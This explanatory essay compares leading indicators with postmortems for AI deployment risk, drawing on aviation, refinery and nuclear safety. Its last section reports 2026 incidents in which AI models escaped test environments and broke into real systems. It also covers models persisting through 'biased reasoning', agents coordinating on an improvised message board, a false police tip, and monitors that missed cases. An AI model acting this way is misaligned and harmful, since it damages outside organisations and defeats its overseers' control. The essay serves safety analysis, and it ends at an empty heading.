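# Leading indicators versus postmortems in AI deployment risk

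## What counts as a leading indicator, a postmortem and a governance failure

AI deployment risk is the risk that an AI system does harm after an organisation starts using it. Organisations can watch for this risk by investigating what has gone wrong and by measuring, while nothing seems wrong, whether people can still keep up with checking what the system does. Much of the vocabulary comes from chemical plants and other hazardous industries.

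A hypothetical insurance company uses AI to maintain the software that pays its claims. In January, the AI proposes 400 changes. Ten engineers divide the changes among themselves and review each one for about an hour before it goes live, for a total of 400 hours. The changes are good, so managers give the AI more of the work, and the number of changes rises steadily to 1,600 in December. The same ten engineers still have only 400 hours a month for review, so each change now gets an average of fifteen minutes. Throughout the year, no customer receives a wrong payment and no system goes down.

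The insurer's AI is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as changing code, sending messages or calling other software. In the legal study *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, revising them as it learns more. The agent can also bring in other AI systems and software tools, and it acts directly on outside systems, even making payments. Because the agent chooses the means, its user can't fully predict what it will do, so somebody has to review what it did or is about to do.

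The insurer's incident count, zero for twelve months, is a *lagging indicator*, a count of harm or failure that has already happened. The average reading time per change is a candidate for a *leading indicator*, which is a measurement that should change before harm occurs, early enough to act on. It fell by three quarters while the incident count stayed at zero. (It's only a candidate because reading time might turn out to have little to do with later harm. That needs evidence.)

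A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose that in October one of the agent's changes would have paid some claims twice, but an accounts clerk happened to notice odd totals the evening before it was due to go live. The insurer lost nothing, and the event will not appear in any statistics unless the clerk reports it. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that in many cases it is purely chance whether a system failure has a minor or a catastrophic outcome.

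A *postmortem* is the investigation an organisation carries out after an incident to find causes and remedies. Software companies also use the word for the written report. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, describes a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, its root causes and the steps that should prevent a recurrence. Google's postmortems are "blameless", meaning that the writers assume everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew, because people who fear punishment keep problems to themselves. Teams decide in advance what requires a postmortem. Common triggers are an outage that users notice, any loss of data, an emergency intervention by the engineer on duty, a slow recovery and a failure of monitoring. None of these happened in the insurer's year. Anyone with a stake in an event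 may also ask Google for a postmortem, but only after an event has occurred.

### A failure without an incident

*Governance failure* is the state in which an organisation can no longer reliably check, stop or correct what its AI systems do, whether or not harm has followed. It can last for months before any harm occurs. Suppose a competent engineer needs at least half an hour to understand a typical change to the claims software. The insurer's average time per change fell below that once the agent passed 800 changes a month, which would have been in May if the volume rose steadily. From then on, the company could not reliably check the agent's work, but its incident statistics did not show this.

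This is a failure even though every customer has the right money, because by December the engineers no longer read enough of the agent's work to know how good it was. In January they knew because they had read it properly. The work may well be as good as it was then, in which case reading less has done no harm.

An organisation can lose the ability to stop or correct an agent even while it can still check it. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion column from an operations research society, treats governance as an ability that a company should be able to demonstrate at any moment: knowing what each of its agents may do, what each has done, and how quickly someone can stop it. According to the column, companies lose this ability when they widen an agent's permissions a little at a time without reviewing the total, or install an emergency stop and never test it under realistic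 conditions. The column offers no data on how common this is, so it is better read as a description of the mechanism.

According to HSE, most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and senior managers who believed that the controls were working as designed are often surprised when a major incident reveals the deterioration.

### How little a clean record proves

Low incident numbers reassure people. *Leading Indicators Public Notice Questions*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, describes senior managers who see low injury rates and conclude that their safety programme works. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) starts from a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a speaker called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported an incident at the site.

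A short calculation gives the strength of such evidence. Suppose incidents happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of $r$ a month. The chance of seeing none in $n$ months is then $e^{-rn}$. The higher the true rate, the luckier a clean run would have to be, so one can ask how high the rate could go before a clean run had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad rn = \ln 20 \approx 3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 3/n$$

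This is the upper 95% bound on the monthly rate. For the insurer, $n$ is 12, so the bound is 0.25 incidents a month, or three a year. A company with a true rate of three incidents a year will still have no incidents in about one year out of twenty. Lowering the bound to one incident a year takes three years without an incident, and lowering it to one every five years takes fifteen.

Doctors know a version of the same rule that counts patients instead of months. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. When $n$ is above 30, the risk of a given complication may still be as high as $3/n$ per operation after $n$ operations without one.

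The calculation rests on two assumptions, both doubtful in the insurer's case. The first is that the rate is constant. The agent made four times as many changes in December as in January, so it may be fairer to count changes than months. Over the year it made about 12,000 changes without an incident, which puts the upper bound at 1 incident in 4,000 changes. At December's pace of 1,600 changes a month, that bound allows one incident every two and a half months. Counting changes still assumes that a change an engineer read for fifteen minutes is no more dangerous than one read for an hour. If only the last three months resemble the present, $n$ is 3 and the bound is one incident a month.

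The calculation also assumes that people notice every incident. If the insurer notices only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles, to one every two months. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on the harms of medical treatments, recommends that when a trial reports zero events, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A company that has stopped reading most of its agents' work closely would struggle to say how thoroughly it had looked.

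The bound of about one incident every four months is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the insurer's clean year. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, point out that such a bound is too pessimistic as a best guess. Their own estimate after $n$ trials without an event is roughly $1/(2.5n)$, which gives the insurer one bad month in thirty if each month counts as one trial. Breitung and Maes prefer $1/(n+2)$, which follows from initially treating every possible probability as equally likely, and which gives one bad month in fourteen.

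When the data are this thin, the answer depends heavily on what else one knows. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for openly including that knowledge in the estimate, and warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in later decisions. In this case, the insurer also knows that each change gets a quarter of the reading it used to get.

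### Checking work and the capacity to do it

Most leading indicators of AI oversight are based on the idea that three properties of an AI deployment create checking work, and that reviewers' time and attention limit how much of that work gets done.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding. When an agent suggests an action and an employee carries it out, the employee checks the suggestion in the process, at least in principle. When the agent acts by itself, nobody does that check unless someone schedules it as separate work. INFORMS points out that companies adopt agents precisely to remove the human bottleneck, so they remove the check deliberately. A faster agent takes more actions a month, which means there is more to check and more can happen before anyone steps in. Complexity determines how long each check takes. An engineer might need ten minutes to check a change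 to the wording of a letter and a whole afternoon for one that alters how claims, accounts and fraud detection fit together. Checks take even longer when agents hand work to one another, because a reviewer has to trace an error back through several of them.

Review capacity does not automatically grow with any of this. The insurer has ten reviewers and 400 hours, and it would still have 400 hours if the agent proposed 5,000 changes. Software can and often should do part of the checking, but the company then needs to know how many faults the software misses. Once checking work exceeds capacity, a backlog builds, reviewers check less carefully, or some work goes undone. Hasty checking is harder to spot than a backlog because a hurried approval looks like a careful one in the records. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who are supposed to judge an AI's suggestions will at some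 point just rubber-stamp them. If the company measures both checking work and review capacity in hours, it can track the ratio between them from month to month.

Reed and colleagues go further and argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing risk when AI acts autonomously. That seems too strong as a general rule. An investigation can still prevent similar incidents, and many of the mistakes agents make are small and reversible. The argument is strongest where an agent can do something large and irreversible before anyone looks.

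### Leading and lagging are relative terms

Whether an event is a leading indicator depends on the outcome being predicted. Suppose the insurer's engineers stop trying to read every change, and in December one goes live unreviewed. For the manager who decides on staffing, the missed review is a late sign, because the team was already too small in the summer. For a policyholder it is an early sign, because the unread change may contain a fault that could go unnoticed for weeks before it causes a wrong payment.

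Safety specialists have argued for years about what counts as a leading indicator. HSE asks companies to set a leading and a lagging indicator for each important safeguard. The leading indicator tracks weaknesses found in routine checks, and the lagging indicator tracks weaknesses revealed by an incident or other adverse event, whether or not it causes harm. Hopkins (2009) observes in *Thinking about process safety indicators* that this makes lead and lag "relative terms", defined by reference to the performance of a particular control. He also finds HSE's guide inconsistent, because it defines failures found in testing as leading but includes them in an example of a lagging indicator.

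Near misses are the hardest events to classify. Under CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from an American chemical industry body, they can count as lagging indicators if they come from actual incidents with little or no consequence, or as leading indicators if they come from proactive checks of how well a system performs. Travers (2016), who worked on the HSE guide, disagrees in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* He argues that some safeguard has already failed in a near miss, so people should treat it as an unwanted outcome rather than a lucky escape. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The insurer's double payments, caught the evening before release, were a lagging indicator of the failure in code review but a leading indicator of financial loss. At a public meeting summarised in OSHA's *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes*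 (2019), some participants wanted to place all indicators on a spectrum from the beginning of a process to its end, and others complained that "leading indicator" had no clear, widely held definition. Most of this confusion goes away once people name the event that an indicator is supposed to precede.

Hopkins thinks the labels matter little and cares more about whether events happen often enough to form a rate. If years can pass without an event, an annual rate is meaningless, and a single event doesn't show that safety is getting worse. An industry may have enough fatal accidents to track even if any one site has none for years. He advises counting the unwanted events themselves wherever they are frequent enough, and otherwise moving back along the chain of causes only as far as the first thing that can be counted. A company whose agents put twenty faults a week into live software should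 therefore count those faults before it builds a more sophisticated measure. The insurer has had no incidents and only one near miss, which it may not have on file, so it has to go further back, to the reviews.

The insurer has to choose its measure carefully. Hopkins is wary of indicators that record only whether a safety activity took place, because people can keep up the quantity by letting the quality slip, while believing they are doing nothing wrong. If the engineers approve every change, the insurer's share of changes reviewed will be 100% in both January and December, even though the reading time behind each approval will have fallen from an hour to fifteen minutes.

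## How aviation, chemical plants and nuclear power learn from accidents and near misses

Airlines, refineries and nuclear plants face a harsher version of the insurer's problem. Serious accidents at any one site are too rare to give a reliable rate and too harmful to wait for. All three industries investigate their accidents and also collect evidence on days when nobody gets hurt.

### From an accident to a changed rule

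On 17 April 2018 a fan blade broke inside the left engine of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 flying from New York to Dallas. Pieces of the engine's cover hit the fuselage and knocked out a window, and a passenger died. Thousands of other aircraft had the same type of engine.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ran the investigation. It is a US agency independent of the airlines and of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules. This independence matters because the FAA's own decisions may be among the causes. The NTSB cannot fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Engineers from the airline and the manufacturers help with the technical work but have no say in the findings.

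Investigators quickly found a fatigue crack at the root of the broken blade. Three days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to all operators of a given type of aircraft or engine. Airlines had 20 days to use ultrasound to inspect the fan blades of every engine of that model that had made at least 30,000 flights. The FAA estimated that there were 681 such engines worldwide. The European regulator issued a matching order.

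The NTSB investigated for another nineteen months and published its "probable cause", the formal finding on why an accident happened, in November 2019. The finding covered the crack and explained that the broken blade had killed someone because it struck the engine case at a point where the impact tore the cover loose. The NTSB recommended that Boeing redesign the cover and that airlines fit the new design to existing aircraft. Such recommendations are not binding. The FAA must respond within 90 days but may decline, and airlines must comply only once the FAA turns the recommendation into a directive or regulation. The FAA first proposed mandatory changes to the cover in December 2023.

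There had been a warning in August 2016, when a blade failed in the same way on another Southwest 737, which landed with nobody hurt. A year later the FAA proposed compulsory inspections, but it was still working on the rule when the passenger died.

### Reports and recordings from ordinary flights

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

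Two years later the Aviation Safety Reporting System began taking confidential reports of near misses from pilots, controllers and others. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because people hesitate to confess to an agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, although this protection excludes crimes and accidents. The reports are good for revealing hazards but poor for measuring how common they are, since a rise in reports may only mean that more people are reporting.

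Flight-data analysis lets airlines find some problems that nobody has noticed or reported. Airlines download recordings from ordinary flights, and software picks out those that left a defined range, for example by approaching the runway too fast or too steeply. Analysts can then calculate how many approaches in every thousand were unstable, compare airports and see whether a change in training has helped. An airline can learn that landings at one airport are getting worse while all of them still end safely.

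### Texas City

Refineries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, crushed fingers, vehicle accidents and other events that mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic material inside the equipment. In early 2005, BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, had an injury rate one third of the industry average.

An explosion and fire at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents much as the NTSB investigates air crashes. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), reconstructs the day almost minute by minute.

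Workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. Its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and during the night a crew filled the tower above that span. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the incident. A second, independent alarm failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The operator who had filled the tower went home about an hour early, leaving a single vague line in the logbook.

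The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the tower's outlet valve closed, because the operator at the controls believed he had orders not to send the product to storage. At 10:47 the only supervisor with experience of the unit left for a family emergency, and no one with that experience replaced him. The liquid kept rising, but the gauge reading fell. The gauge was submerged and responded to density, which dropped as the furnace heated the liquid. At 1:04 p.m. the gauge showed 7.9 feet, while the true level was 158 feet.

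By then the operator, worried that nothing was leaving the tower, had opened the outlet. For a few minutes this made things worse, because the hot liquid flowing out passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower expanded and spilled over the top. Three relief valves opened and sent the overflow to a 1950s-design drum and vent stack, which had no flare to burn off the vapour. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and formed a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

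CSB looked beyond the operator and the closed valve to earlier startups, and found that the operators' deviations were normal. Over five years, the level had gone above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's startups, and in nearly half of the startups it had stayed there for more than an hour. The control system had recorded all of this, but managers did not review the recordings. Flammable material had also escaped from the same stack in eight earlier incidents, and the refinery investigated two of them as safety incidents.

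At BP's Texas City refinery, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery aimed to complete 90% of its process safety tasks on time; it completed 95% on time in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The process safety manager said the rate had fallen after the company stopped counting it towards bonuses. But in July 2004, local managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. According to the CSB, BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

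At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned a separate inquiry chaired by former secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found significant process safety problems at all five of the company's US refineries. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted in Izundu).

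The theory behind the mistake is the "accident triangle", in which many minor accidents form the base and a few fatal ones the tip. People often take this to mean that fewer cut fingers will lead to fewer explosions, but measures that prevent minor injuries, such as handrails and seat belts, don't fix a broken level gauge. Whewell (2012), presenting an offshore regulator's view at a CSB hearing, calls the triangle largely discredited for managing fatal accidents and irrelevant to controlling major accident risks, except as a sign of one limited aspect of safety management.

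The regulator OSHA had made the same mistake as BP. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, OSHA promised to stop setting its inspection priorities by injury rates alone. Yet from 1995 until the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at any oil refinery. BP had also been warned by incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, which led Britain's regulator to conclude that injury rates do not measure the risk of a major accident. Both warnings came from competent postmortems, but neither changed what people measured at Texas City.

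### An indicator for each barrier

The Grangemouth investigation also prompted HSG254, the HSE guide to process safety indicators. HSE published it in 2006, between the Texas City explosion and the two major reports on that accident. Users of the guide start with a specific accident, such as an overfilled tank, and identify the safeguards, or barriers, meant to prevent it. They then give each barrier one lagging indicator and one or two leading ones.

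In the guide's example for instruments and alarms, the desired outcome is that they correctly show when a process has left its safe range. The lagging indicator is the number of critical instruments or alarms that fail in use or during a test. The two leading indicators are the share of tests and the share of repairs done on schedule. Senior managers set a limit for each leading indicator, and HSE insists that the person responsible for the work should not set it. At Texas City, an accurate count of overdue repairs would have included the tower's level gauge, which workers had already reported as faulty, and the glass window for checking the level by eye, which had been unreadable for years.

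HSE also explains how to interpret a disagreement between the two kinds of indicator. If the leading indicators look bad but the outcome is fine, the company is probably measuring something too far from the safeguard that matters. If the leading indicators look good but the outcome is bad, the safeguard probably doesn't work, however diligently people carry it out.

CSB wanted a common standard for the whole industry and recommended that the American Petroleum Institute and the steelworkers' union develop one. The institute published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010. It sorts indicators into four tiers:

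| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with the most serious consequences | The explosion of 23 March 2005 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A leak that causes a small fire |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower filled above its safe limit |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | Overdue repairs to a level gauge |

Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly, so their definitions have to be strict enough to allow comparison. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for use within a site, where the indicators can fit its equipment. They are more useful for early warning but harder to compare between companies.

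### Colour bands at nuclear plants

HSE leaves each company to decide how to respond when an indicator passes its limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further when it redesigned its reactor oversight in 2000. It gave each performance indicator up to four colour bands, from green through white and yellow to red, and decided in advance how its inspectors would respond to each band.

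One indicator was the number of unplanned scrams, or sudden reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year's running. A rate of up to 3 was green, above 3 white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red. For example, a reactor with four scrams in 8,000 hours had a rate of $4 \times 7{,}000 / 8{,}000 = 3.5$, which was white. A plant with only green results got the normal inspections. A white result brought an additional inspection to check that the operator had understood and fixed the cause. Worse results, or more of them, brought broader inspections and involved more senior officials, and the most severe response was an order to shut down.

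A scram usually harms nobody, since it is a safety system working as intended. The NRC set the limit between green and white from the industry's past performance, to pick out unusual plants. It based the higher limits on calculations of how much a given number of scrams would add to the risk of reactor core damage.

Even so, a plant can be dangerous while its performance indicators are green. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The plant's indicators were green, and none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

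### Do the labels matter?

The Baker Panel faulted BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks this confuses whether an indicator is leading or lagging with which hazard it measures. BP's injury rates, he argues, measured the wrong hazard. A leading indicator of personal safety, such as the share of workers trained to use ladders, would have been just as useless for preventing an overfilled tower. He also notes that the most important indicator the panel recommended, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries, is lagging.

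Instead of the two labels, Hopkins distinguishes between measures of safety activity, failures found through that activity, and failures in use. For alarms, these would be the share of tests done on time, the share of tests failed, and the number of times an alarm failed to sound when needed. A plant can test every alarm on schedule and find that half of them are broken. His rule is to count unwanted events where possible, so failures in use come first, because each one has brought the plant closer to an accident.

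*Safety Science* published Hopkins's essay in 2009 with replies from other specialists. Some defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators, while others shared his indifference to it. HSE's advice on conflicting indicators is a good reason to keep the distinction. When a company calls one measure leading and another lagging, it claims that the first affects the second, and it can check that claim against its own records. Without such a claim, a mismatch between the two would mean nothing. Hopkins is right, though, that the label alone doesn't make a measure relevant.

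Hopkins is also wary of tying bonuses to indicators. At Texas City, cost-cutting determined 50% of most workers' bonus, and safety, measured by injuries, determined 10%. Even this small share seems to have driven reported injuries to very low levels. Hopkins supports adding process safety to bonuses, but he warns that a bonus gives managers one more reason to sacrifice quality for quantity.

### How well leading indicators predict accidents

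The right indicators did get worse at Texas City before the explosion. Leaks rose by half in two years, and safety tasks fell behind. But the case is famous because the refinery blew up, and studying only sites that had disasters can make an indicator look more predictive than it is. The panel found significant process safety problems at BP's other four US refineries too, and none of them had a comparable explosion in those years. Texas City differed in the scale of its losses. By August 2004 it accounted for 45% of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents over five years, and for more than 90% of that year's.

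A proper test would follow many sites, good and bad, and compare their later accidents. For catastrophic accidents this is close to impossible. CSB cites a count of 144 refineries in the United States. Suppose that each has a catastrophic accident once a century on average, which makes about 14 in ten years. Suppose also that an indicator flags half of the refineries, and that these really are twice as dangerous as the rest. The flagged half should then have nine or ten of the 14 accidents. A split that uneven happens too often by chance to be convincing. To meet the usual 5% standard of evidence, at least 11 of the 14 would have to fall in the flagged half:

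$$P(X \ge 11) = \sum_{k=11}^{14} \binom{14}{k}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{14-k} \approx 0.26$$

After a decade of data from every refinery in the country, a useful indicator would still fail the test about three times in four. Researchers can get firmer results by predicting more frequent events, such as small leaks or minor injuries, but then they have to assume that whatever predicts these events also predicts explosions. Texas City shows that this assumption can fail badly for injuries. It's safer for leaks, because an explosion of this kind begins with one.

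The IChemE Safety Centre, part of a professional body for chemical engineers, cautions companies that lagging measures will not necessarily predict future losses of control, and that leading measures "are also not predictive of the future", although they give managers a chance to act on developments. That chance is a reasonable basis for using leading measures, because an overdue repair to an alarm is worth doing even if no one can calculate how much it lowers the chance of an explosion.

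### What learning from accidents requires

All three industries therefore use investigations to learn which safeguards matter and routine measurements to check whether those safeguards still work. For example, the Southwest investigation led to ongoing ultrasound inspections to find cracks before they can break a blade.

Learning from accidents depends on people noticing failures. People readily notice a window breaking at altitude, but the failed alarm at Texas City went unnoticed for a whole shift. People must also report what they notice, because the law either requires them to or protects them when they do. Texas City nominally had reporting systems, but the business plan written just before the explosion listed underreporting of incidents, due to fear of the consequences, as one of the main risks.

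The same equipment also has to stay in service. The FAA's directive was worth issuing because hundreds of old engines of the same design would keep flying for years. Finally, the equipment must not change much before investigators finish. The NTSB took nineteen months to determine the probable cause, and its recommendation was still useful because the 737 fleet had changed little between 2018 and 2019. A company may replace its AI agent several times in nineteen months.

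## Why postmortems of AI deployments often come late

A postmortem can't begin until somebody knows something went wrong. In 2026, two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, learned that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both published dated accounts, so readers can check how quickly people noticed and reported the failures, and whether the models stayed in use long enough for the investigations to be useful.

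Misbehaviour is more likely in cybersecurity tests than in everyday use, because the tests reward a model for persistence and for getting around obstacles. But few companies that deploy AI have the developers' expertise or equally complete records of what their agents do, so an ordinary company would probably not notice a similar failure any sooner.

### The break-ins at Anthropic

Before Anthropic releases a new version of its Claude models, it measures how good the model is at hacking. In a typical test, the model has to retrieve a secret from another machine on a simulated network. A testing company called Irregular built some of these simulations. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected.

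In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got onto the internet during a test and broke into real systems. Three more incidents followed, the first in April. In the most serious one, a model reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of these incidents at the time.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account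 on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

Anthropic started looking for incidents because another company had had an accident. It then needed about a day to find ones that had gone unnoticed, the longest for three months or more.

In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set of runs that the July search had missed, which included the January break-in. It then widened the search to 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have done this review by hand, because at one minute per record it would take about 153,000 hours, or some 85 working years.

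### How long detection took

*Detection lag* is the time between an event and the organisation's discovery of it. Anthropic has given only the month of the earliest break-ins, so their lags are ranges. For April, the lag is between 85 days (30 April to 24 July) and 114 days (1 April to 24 July). For the January incident, it is between 182 days (31 January to 1 August) and 242 days (1 January to 31 August).

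In a smaller incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, so detection took 72 days. The police told reporters that they had been unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, nine days after finding it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them.

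| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182 to 242 days |
| Earliest break-ins found in Anthropic's July review | April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Renewed internet access by OpenAI's models | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |

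These figures probably understate how long detection takes, because the table omits incidents that nobody has found yet, and the hardest ones to find are the most likely to be missing. On 30 July, the longest lag Anthropic knew of was under four months. The discovery in August raised it to at least six months.

A company also can't rely on its victims to notice and report an incident. Hugging Face has a security team that watches for attacks, and it spotted its intruder and announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The police, however, had no particular reason to suspect that an AI model had written one of their tips.

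### Records that nobody read

As at Texas City, the evidence was on record, in logs of every step Anthropic's models took. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched only some high-risk tests in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the logs afterwards.

Sampling works well for common faults and badly for rare ones. The four break-ins took place in seven runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a company reviews a random 5% of its runs. The chance that all seven fall outside the sample is

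$$0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

so the company would most likely miss every one. Even if a bad run lands in the sample, the reviewer still has to recognise it.

At OpenAI, some staff did see warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents going online when they shouldn't have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed one of the routes the agents had used, and allowed testing to resume. The agents were online again three days later. The leaders of the 5 July response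 did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

OpenAI's detection lag therefore depends on the start date and on what counts as discovery by the organisation. The lag is 11 days counting from the renewed access on 8 July, and 54 days counting from 26 May. It is close to zero if the internal team's observation counts as discovery, but that reading is generous because the people who could have stopped the tests didn't have the information. Similarly, United's warning about the approach to Dulles didn't reach TWA, though OpenAI's warning only had to be passed on within one company.

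### Explanations take longer than discoveries

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It argued that the models had treated their environment as a simulation because they had been told it was one. The company was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped after identifying its target as real.

By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

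Much of the new evidence came from reruns, in which Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the original records, sometimes after changing what they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, behaved much the same when Anthropic strengthened the evidence that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The newest model's original decision to stop was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because in most reruns it continued the attack.

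Anthropic need not have waited until September. The FAA ordered inspections three days after the Southwest accident, long before the NTSB had established the probable cause. A quick account lets others check their own systems, as OpenAI's did for Anthropic. But a company may stop at the quick account, especially when the apparent cause is a configuration error that is easy to fix. Even the longer investigation found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

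AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB with a legal right to investigate, so outsiders depend on agreements with the company concerned. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI incident with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Under earlier, tighter terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claims from an internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, which no airline has over an NTSB report, but it made no redactions.

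### What the postmortems achieved

The investigations led Anthropic to make several changes, the most important of which may be real-time monitoring of its cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, software now blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. When the monitor recognises an incident, Anthropic now learns of it within moments instead of months. The runs behind the four break-ins each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a quick alert could have cut them short.

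Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, a test environment should have no internet connection, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should check that the task has a solution, since a model that can't finish a task by permitted means may look for others. They should also monitor the model as it works, and tell it what it must not do instead of only describing what it supposedly can't do.

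In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the false homicide tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police. It also covers other cases, including some in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. The company considers these much less severe than the break-ins and says that the cases identified so far had minimal impact. Nevertheless, it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The article also reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

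It is less clear how well the new monitors will work on unfamiliar failures. The real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried them on the known incidents, but those incidents inspired the monitors, so this was about the easiest test they could face. A separate set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the situation as having no real stakes.

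The postmortems drew attention to a gap in monitoring. Anthropic had strengthened its security and monitoring in the spring, and had even frozen changes to its training environments for about a month. But it says the monitoring work overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. A leading indicator would have missed evaluations too if the company had calculated it only for the systems it was already worried about.

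### New models arrive before old investigations end

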